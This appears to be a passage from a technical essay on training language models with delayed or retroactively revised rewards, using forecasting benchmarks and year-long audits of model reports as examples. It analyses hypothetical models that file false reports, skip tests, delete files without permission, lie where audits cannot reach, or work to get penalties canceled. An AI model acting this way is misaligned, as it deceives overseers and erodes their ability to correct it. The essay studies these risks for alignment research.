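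The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. If researchers in June collect resolved questions of the form "Will this happen before December?", they will likely get only those where the event has already happened, so the model could learn to answer yes whenever the deadline is far away. Turtel and colleagues limited their test set to questions that were due to close before they assembled it. An audit has a similar problem if obvious falsehoods take a month to confirm and subtle ones take a year.

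*TEMPO* (2026) found that models told to ignore information from after the cutoff still cited later closing prices when they ranked stocks. Searching only for documents dated before the cutoff often made leakage worse. A special training procedure reduced measured leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Chandak and colleagues avoid online search because publishers update old articles and search rankings reflect later events. Instead, they use monthly snapshots of news and retrieve nothing from the last month before a question resolves. They also remove hints from the questions. When they skipped that step, training made the model worse at forecasting.

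Recall can also be hard to detect afterwards. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), which studies economic forecasts based on central-bank texts, notes that comparing accuracy with and without a suspect model takes more data than a macroeconomic series provides. Auditors with a few dozen verdicts would have the same difficulty.

Any fixed set of forecasting questions therefore loses value, as Chandak and colleagues point out, as developers adopt newer models whose training text includes the answers. A year-long audit is at risk because the model keeps training on new text, which may discuss what the auditors are investigating.

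### Forecasts that wait for their scores

Replaying old questions also limits what the model can learn. Mantic's system gathered the background information for each question before training began, so the model learned to interpret it but not to search for it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) lets an agent search the current web through a filter that blocks content that is too recent or reveals the answer, but the results still differ from what the agent would have found at the time of the question.

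*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on live forecasts so that it can't find the outcomes in advance. Each evening at 20:00, the agent receives 500 questions that should resolve the next day. It searches the web and makes four forecasts per question, and the program stores the trajectories. At 20:30 the next evening, the program looks up the outcomes, adds the Brier rewards to the stored trajectories and updates the model with GRPO. By the time of this update, each trajectory is a day old.

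If the experiments followed this timetable exactly, the data also had a small policy lag. The agent would start on Tuesday's questions at 20:00, half an hour before the program trained on Monday's. By the time Tuesday's outcomes came in, the policy would have had one more round of training than the version that made the forecasts. With about 320 resolved questions a day in groups of 32, that round would be roughly ten gradient updates. Avoiding the lag would require skipping every other evening or finishing each round of training before starting the next questions.

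Han and colleagues trained three agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration (how well the stated probabilities match actual frequencies) generally improved. All versions answered the same 500 test questions on the same day, so easier questions do not explain the gains. But no agent received its rewards immediately, so the experiment does not show whether the one-day delay hurt performance.

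On average, 36% of the questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, and the program discarded them. The agent could hardly exploit this, because its forecast did not affect whether the outcome was published, and an invalid forecast earned the lowest possible reward of −1. But the rule wasted many forecasts whose outcomes might have appeared a day or two later. Han and colleagues leave these longer delays to future work. Another option is a provisional reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), for example, trains a model to match the current market price instead of the final outcome.

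### Whether a verdict can score a new answer

Forecasts can be repeated because the event does not depend on them. Let $x$ be the question with its background information, $y$ the model's answer and $z$ the outcome. If the reward is a known function $R(x, y, z)$, and $z$ would have been the same whatever the model answered, the program can compute the gradient from new answers:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

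Every importance ratio is 1, however old $z$ is. One outcome can also score a whole group of answers, so GRPO works even if audits are rare. If a verdict only gives the reward for one past answer, the program can't use it to score other answers. For example, when a Cursor user rejects a suggestion, Cursor doesn't learn how they would have reacted to a different one, so it can't show the current model the same code and reuse the reaction to score the new suggestion.

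Some audit findings can be used to score a new model's answers, while others apply only to the run that was audited. Suppose a model reviewed a program and reported no security flaws, and auditors found one a year later. The current model can review the same code, and trainers can score its answer against the auditors' finding. But if the auditors found that the model had deleted a user's files without permission, a new model might do the job differently, and someone would have to judge that run separately.

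A report about which tests the model ran falls between these cases. The auditors have established from the logs what happened, so the program can give the current model the old record up to where the report began, ask for a new report, and check it against the same facts. This trains the model to describe the old run truthfully, but it cannot penalize the decision to skip a test, because that decision is part of the old record. The old record may also describe situations that the current policy rarely gets into.

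| What the audit establishes | What it can score | What training can use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an event happened | Any new forecast | New forecasts from earlier information |
| Whether a program had a flaw | Any new review of that program | New reviews of the old code |
| Which tests a past run included | Any new report on that run | New reports based on the old record |
| Whether a past action was harmful | Only that action | The old trajectory, corrected if the policy has changed |

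Querying the model again also avoids most of the side effects of penalizing a habit the model has already dropped, since the habit will not appear in the new answers. But if a falsehood still appears in one in a thousand reports, the program might have to query the model many times to get an example.

If the program can't prompt the model with the question again, it has to either use the old trajectory, correcting for any change in the policy, or drop it. Dropping it is reasonable if the policy has changed so much that the correction would be mostly noise, as long as the model can't influence which trajectories the program drops.

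### Holding a policy still for months

Cursor's method becomes much slower as the wait gets longer. At 1.5 to 2 hours per cycle, the Tab model can complete 12 to 16 cycles a day, or more than 4,000 a year. With a month-long audit it could complete 12 a year, and with a year-long audit only one. *Future-as-Label* used 160 batches of 32 questions, which would take more than 13 years at one batch a month.

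A larger batch would only partly compensate for this. It makes the gradient less noisy, but the gradient still gives the best direction only near the current weights. If the program takes many steps on one batch, the policy moves away from the one that produced the data, and the later steps train on stale data.

The model also could not learn anything else in the meantime. A developer could keep one copy unchanged for the auditors and continue training another, but the verdicts would match the current policy of only the unchanged copy. Applying them to the other copy would require a correction for everything it had learned since.

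Jackson and colleagues expect Cursor's agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback would be less frequent but more informative, because users would judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Waiting half a day for better feedback might be worthwhile, but waiting a year would leave the model almost untrained.

Jain notes that most other developers give users a new model only with a named release every few months, so a three-month audit might finish while the audited model was still in service. The developer could then update that model with a policy lag of zero, but would probably already be training a successor. If the successor came from a different base model, the old trajectories would be even further from its policy, and if it tokenized text differently, the per-token importance ratios would be undefined. The developer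 could still ask the successor the questions that the audit had resolved, provided its training text did not contain the answers.

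## Rewards revised after the fact: when the model anticipates the later update

If a developer can neither keep a policy unchanged for a year nor put the old question to a new model, the program can score each report immediately with a best guess, then revise the score when the facts come in. The model keeps learning in the meantime, and the revision only has to correct the error in the guess.

### A best guess first, the facts later

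The proposal comes from a debate about whether AI systems might take control from people. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra (2022) imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning from human feedback on many kinds of tasks. As one of its ordinary safety measures, Magma searches for bad behavior that earned a positive reward by mistake and changes that reward to a large negative one. Cotra expects this to improve Alex's everyday behavior, but she argues that it would also shift the highest-scoring strategy toward avoiding whatever people could plausibly punish later, which is not the same as being honest.

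In the comments, Peter McCluskey guessed that Alex would care mostly about near-term results, because they are easier to train on. Cotra replied that the "retroactive editing of rewards" is a natural default (the forum LessWrong collects her reply under *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*). Even if an episode lasts only an hour, she expects developers to compute its reward as late as they can, because this would help the model learn to plan further ahead. This need not slow training down, because Alex gets a best-guess reward right away and the developers keep editing it as they learn more.

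Another commenter, called Not Relevant, compared this to people thinking worse of an old decision after seeing how badly it turned out. Cotra replied that a late negative update on a situation and an action has the same effect as changing the original reward. This is arithmetically correct for a single report and small steps.

### One false report, rewarded and then corrected

Take the policy with two possible reports again, and let $x$ be the false report's logit minus the true report's. The probability of a false report is then $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. An update on a false report with reward $R$ changes $x$ by

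$$\Delta x = R\,(1-p).$$

These are unit steps, equivalent to a learning rate of one half when the two logits move separately. There is no baseline.

The policy starts at $p = 0.5$ and files a false report that looks good, so the program gives it a provisional reward of +1. This raises $x$ from 0 to 0.5 and $p$ to 0.62. Auditors then find that the report was false, so its reward should have been −1. The program has already applied +1, so the revision must add −2.

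Without an off-policy correction, the revision changes $x$ by $-2 \times 0.38$, and $p$ falls to 0.44. The correction multiplies that change by the importance ratio, 0.62/0.5 or about 1.24, and $p$ falls to 0.39.

| Training on one false report | Probability of a false report afterwards |
|---|---|
| Immediate penalty of 1 | 0.38 |
| Reward of 1, then a revision of −2 with the importance ratio | 0.39 |
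| Reward of 1, then a revision of −2 without the ratio | 0.44 |
| Reward of 1, then a penalty of only 1 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the program applies the penalty the report should have received, without correcting for the provisional reward. The model ends up slightly more likely to file false reports than it was at the start. An audit system therefore has to store every provisional reward along with the report's text and token probabilities.

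The first three results differ because the steps are large. With steps a tenth of the size, all three end at about 0.488. As with a single penalty, the length of the wait by itself makes no difference.

If other training has changed the policy, the revision may not even cancel the original reward. The provisional reward raised $x$ by 0.5 when the model filed the report. If $p$ has risen to 0.9 by the time the verdict arrives, the revision lowers $x$ by only 0.2, or by 0.36 with the importance ratio. The *Appendices* to Cotra's post make a similar point without numbers. An immediate reward for an action strengthens whatever led the model to try it, and a later penalty may not be enough to reverse that.

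### Many rewards before the first revision

In practice, the program would give many provisional rewards before it revised any. If the model files ten false reports in a row and each earns +1, $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Three immediate penalties in a row would have lowered $p$ to 0.13.

Suppose all ten verdicts then arrive together and the program computes one update from them. Without importance ratios, $p$ falls to 0.59, which is still higher than at the start, while with them it falls to 0.50, so the ten penalties only undo the ten mistaken rewards. Applying the revisions one at a time, and recomputing the probabilities after each, would work better. The first few would have little effect, but each would make the next more effective, and $p$ would end at about 0.003 even without ratios. The habit is reversible in this small example, although the model would have filed many more false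 reports in the meantime.

Rare audits cause a more lasting problem. Without provisional rewards, rare audits only make the average update smaller. With them, every unaudited false report keeps its +1. If auditors check one report in twenty and revise the false ones to −1, the average final reward of a false report is

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.9.$$

If true reports earn 0, training still favors lying, however accurate the auditors are. The revised reward would have to be −19 for false reports to average the same as true ones, and −39 for false reports to average −1.

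A baseline can prevent this if the provisional scores don't favor false reports. When all unchecked reports get the same provisional score, every advantage is zero and the program learns nothing from them. Likewise, in GRPO, if four reports on one job all start at +1, the program has no difference to learn from. If auditors later revise one of them to −1, the revision works like an ordinary late verdict.

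However, provisional scores are useless unless they differ between reports, and a false claim that every test passed may well look better than an honest admission that the model skipped two. A designer could split the score, immediately rewarding work that a program can check and giving the same neutral score to every claim that has to wait for an audit.

### A model that looks ahead

The arithmetic so far covers only how the penalty updates the policy. A model might also anticipate the penalty and take it into account when it writes the report. This is the main objection to the claim that delay doesn't weaken a penalty, because a planning model could discount a late penalty as a person might.

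Suppose a planner knows that a false report will earn +1 today and a revision of −2 in a year. If it discounts by 5% a week, the revision counts as about −0.14 and the report is worth 0.86. If it discounts by 5% a year, the revision counts as −1.9 and the report is worth −0.9. The gradient updates are the same in both cases. A planner that cared only about the final figure in the developer's records would ignore both the provisional reward and the delay.

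Researchers disagree about whether training produces such planners. Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target" argues against mistaking reward for a goal. In ordinary policy-gradient training, reward is a number that strengthens or weakens whatever computations led to an action. Those computations might amount to "describe what the logs show" or "claim success when the user seems impatient," and neither needs to refer to reward. On this view, a late penalty weakens the computations behind the false report, and nothing in the model could discount that penalty.

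The LessWrong commenter cfoster0, replying to Cotra, gave a reason to expect this. The reward is normally not an input to the policy and usually doesn't exist yet when the model acts. Training can more easily make the model's behavior depend on things it can observe at that moment, such as a finish line straight ahead. This reason seems even stronger when the verdict arrives a year later.

Cotra claims that training selects models that work out how to get the most reward over models that "always do the nice thing." This is a claim about behavior, which many different motives could produce, and it does not require a model to value reward for its own sake. People make mistakes when they score a model's work, so the honest action and the highest-scoring action sometimes differ. When they differ, the update favors a model that tracks the score. Turner asked why such a strategy would be selected,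 since developers would be unlikely to discard an impressive model for missing one reward. Cotra answered that she meant selection by gradient descent, not by developers.

Turner also pointed out that neuroscientists know direct brain stimulation can be highly rewarding, yet they do not wire themselves up for it. Knowing about a source of reward is therefore not enough to make someone pursue it. The example is weaker evidence about a model that has already earned rewards by exploiting scoring mistakes.

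The disagreement depends largely on how often honest behavior fails to earn the highest score. Not Relevant thought this would be rare, and that once a model had reliable ways of doing what people want, there would be little pressure to make it care about reward itself. Cotra thought the pressure would be continuous, because evaluators have persistent biases. Accurate revisions should reduce the pressure, since fewer lies would stay rewarded, but they cannot remove it for lies that nobody discovers.

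The kind of program also matters. *Non-myopia stories* is a post that collects reasons why a model might come to care about more than its current training episode. In a discussion under it, Turner accepts that a program optimizes reward if it works mainly by searching explicitly for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Language models fall somewhere between such a program and a simple bundle of habits. They can reason in writing about an audit that their instructions mention, but that reasoning is a product of earlier training.

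Even if a model plans ahead and discounts a future penalty, training still applies that penalty at full size. If an impatient model lies because the audit is a year away, the eventual penalty weakens whatever produced the decision, perhaps including the impatience. Training would thus tend to select against heavy discounting, but only after the first year of lying, and with few opportunities to learn if each verdict takes a year. The model could also avoid the penalty either by not lying or by lying only where no audit would find out, and the update from a caught lie does not by itself distinguish between the two.

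### Evidence on patience

Goli and Singh (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, measured the time preferences of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by asking them to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. They found that both models were less patient than people. GPT-3.5 prioritized the earlier payment regardless of the amounts. GPT-4 weighed the amounts, but its discount rates were still considerably higher than typical human ones.

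These results show that a language model can make impatient choices when a question elicits them. But both models are old, and the payments were hypothetical. A model that prefers $50 today to $80 next month in a survey may be imitating how people answer such questions, and its answer doesn't establish how much weight it would give a penalty in its own training. There is also no reason to assume that models share the dread that seems to have made the taxpayers in Muehlbacher and colleagues' experiment more honest when they had to wait.

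No published experiment seems to have announced an audit to a language model and varied only the delay. Experimenters could tell some copies of a model that the audit will happen tomorrow and others that it will happen in a year, with the same share of reports checked and the same penalty, then compare how often the copies lie. If the rates differed before any penalty had reached the weights, anticipation would have to explain the difference. Without such a test, the effect described in the objection is a real possibility, but its size is unknown.

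### Late judgments and late consequences

Cotra argues that a penalty for something people notice long after an action pushes the model to care about the longer run, but whether it does depends on what they noticed. If auditors find out in December that a claim was already false when the model made it in January, the model could have avoided the penalty by telling the truth, without considering later events. If they penalize the report because a product failed in December, avoiding the penalty requires some understanding of what the report would lead to.

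Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* defines the incentivized episode as the span of time over which training directly pushes a model to take the consequences of its actions into account. If the gradient for an action depends causally on the action's effects over the following month, and penalizes the model for ignoring them, the incentivized episode lasts at least a month. If a reward depends only on facts that were already settled when the model acted, delaying the reward by a year does not by itself lengthen the episode.

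| What the verdict is based on | When it arrives | What it directly trains |
|---|---|---|
| The report, compared with the logs from that day | A year later | Accurate reports |
| The report's actual effects over the next year | A year later | Reports with good effects over that year |
| A reviewer's prediction of those effects | Immediately | Reports whose predicted effects look good |

Carlsmith illustrates the last two cases with a company's profits. Waiting a year to measure the profit from a model's decisions would take too long to repeat many times. A developer can instead reward decisions that a reviewer thinks are likely to raise profits. The reward then doesn't depend on later profits, but the model might still learn to aim for them. It might also learn to aim for the reviewer's approval.

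*Non-myopia stories* gives an example of how the first of these could happen. Programmers score each new software feature by estimating how many users it will attract. A model that learns to make the same estimate can choose features that score well, and so plan for user growth that happens long after training on that feature has ended. Training on immediate rewards can therefore produce a model that looks far ahead, while training on late rewards need not.

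Waiting for the real consequences allows the reward to reflect harms that a reviewer failed to predict. As Carlsmith notes, a reviewer might correctly expect a plan to make the company successful in three years but fail to see that it would also harm outsiders. If the reward is based on that prediction, a harmful plan could receive the same reward as a harmless one, which makes it harder to control what the model comes to value.

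The disadvantage is that longer episodes may encourage longer-term goals than the developer intended. Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make this somewhat more likely because they give the model practice reasoning about the distant future, though he calls part of this view a hazy intuition. Training on a month of consequences still gives a model no direct reason to care about the next million years, and penalizes it if it gives up reward within the month to benefit that later period. If an audit only checks whether reports are true, a designer can avoid the issue by telling the auditors to ignore outcomes.

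### Influence on a verdict still to come

Judging only the original facts does not shorten the incentivized episode if the model can change the verdict after filing the report, because the gradient then also depends on what the model does during the wait. Carlsmith points out that a model which seeks reward within an episode has an incentive to support efforts to control the reward process if they would succeed before the episode ends. A longer wait therefore makes slower efforts worthwhile, from ones that take three weeks in a month-long episode to ones that take eleven months in a year-long episode.

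This gives even a perfectly patient planner a reason to treat a late penalty as smaller. If it expects a chance $q$ each week of getting the penalty $F$ canceled, the expected penalty after $D$ weeks is

$$(1-q)^D F.$$

If $q$ is 1% a week, a penalty due in a year counts as 0.59 of its full size. The formula is the same as for exponential discounting, but here the loss comes from the model's opportunities to affect the verdict, so a designer can reduce it without making the audit faster. If the model has no way to affect the verdict, $q$ is zero and the penalty counts in full despite the year's delay.

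Revised rewards make this harder if the developer can keep editing them indefinitely. A model that pursued its final score would have a reason to care about everything that might affect the record for as long as the editing continued. This would make the incentivized episode much longer than it would be with one audit on a fixed date. The developer could limit it by fixing the evidence and the standard for judging it on the day of filing, and by setting a date after which the reward no longer changes. However, the developer could not then correct the reward using facts that emerged after that date.

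A model with no interest in reward might also learn to influence verdicts, if it happened to do so during training and the resulting rewards reinforced the behavior. A longer wait gives such a model more time to come across an opportunity, but doesn't make it look for one.

### Cooperating with a past self

Behavior that looks like planning can also appear in learners that cannot plan. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the agent 0.5 in the current round and adds 1 to its reward in the next:

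| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, and the researchers set the discount factor to 0, so each update used only that round's reward. They wanted to know whether an agent trained this way would still learn to give up immediate reward for more reward later.

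With plain REINFORCE, the agent almost never cooperated. The bonus from its previous move is the same whichever action it takes now, so on average the bonus cancels out of the gradient as a baseline would, leaving only the advantage of defecting.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues kept the reward and discount factor the same but added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. After a set number of steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of agents from the best-performing 20%, and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Agents that happen to cooperate collect more reward over time, so the procedure copies them more often. Large populations often ended up mostly cooperating, and more frequent rounds of copying made this more likely.

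The agents sometimes cooperated even when the program copied them after every single step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that the procedure also exploits a correlation between rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is receiving the bonus for that earlier cooperation.

A test of this explanation used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The agent had no population or copying, its discount factor was also 0, and it chose a random action 10% of the time. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. When the agent mostly defects, defection usually follows defection and earns −0.5, and when it mostly cooperates, cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0. The estimates mix these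 experiences, so the estimate for cooperation can be about as high as the one for defection, although cooperation earns less in every round.

These agents were extremely simple, and in the REINFORCE experiments the whole policy was a single number. They had no representation of their own training and could not anticipate anything, so their apparent foresight came entirely from selection and misplaced credit. The experiment supports the view that a model can behave as if it wanted later rewards without wanting them. It also shows that setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

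Both mechanisms could occur in an audit. If a developer repeatedly keeps only the versions of a model with the best audit records, this creates an outer selection loop that favors whatever produced those records, including any influence on the auditors. *Non-myopia stories* suggests that engineers' ordinary tuning of training runs may select for long-term behavior in the same way, but notes that this weaker process may not be strong enough to matter. Misplaced credit is easier to avoid. If last year's verdicts arrive this month, the program must attach each one to the report that earned it, not to whatever the model is doing when they arrive.

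Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. An agent that cooperates then benefits the next agent to arrive instead of itself. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE, though it still reached up to 20% with small populations and very short intervals.

Context swapping did not work in a more complicated simulation, where a program recommended news articles that changed both readers' interests and which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate sooner but also changed the readers faster, even with context swapping. Swapping would be harder still to use in audits of a single language model, because it relies on competition between separate learners. If one copy of the model files a report and another answers the auditors' questions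 a year later, any reward still updates the weights that both copies share.
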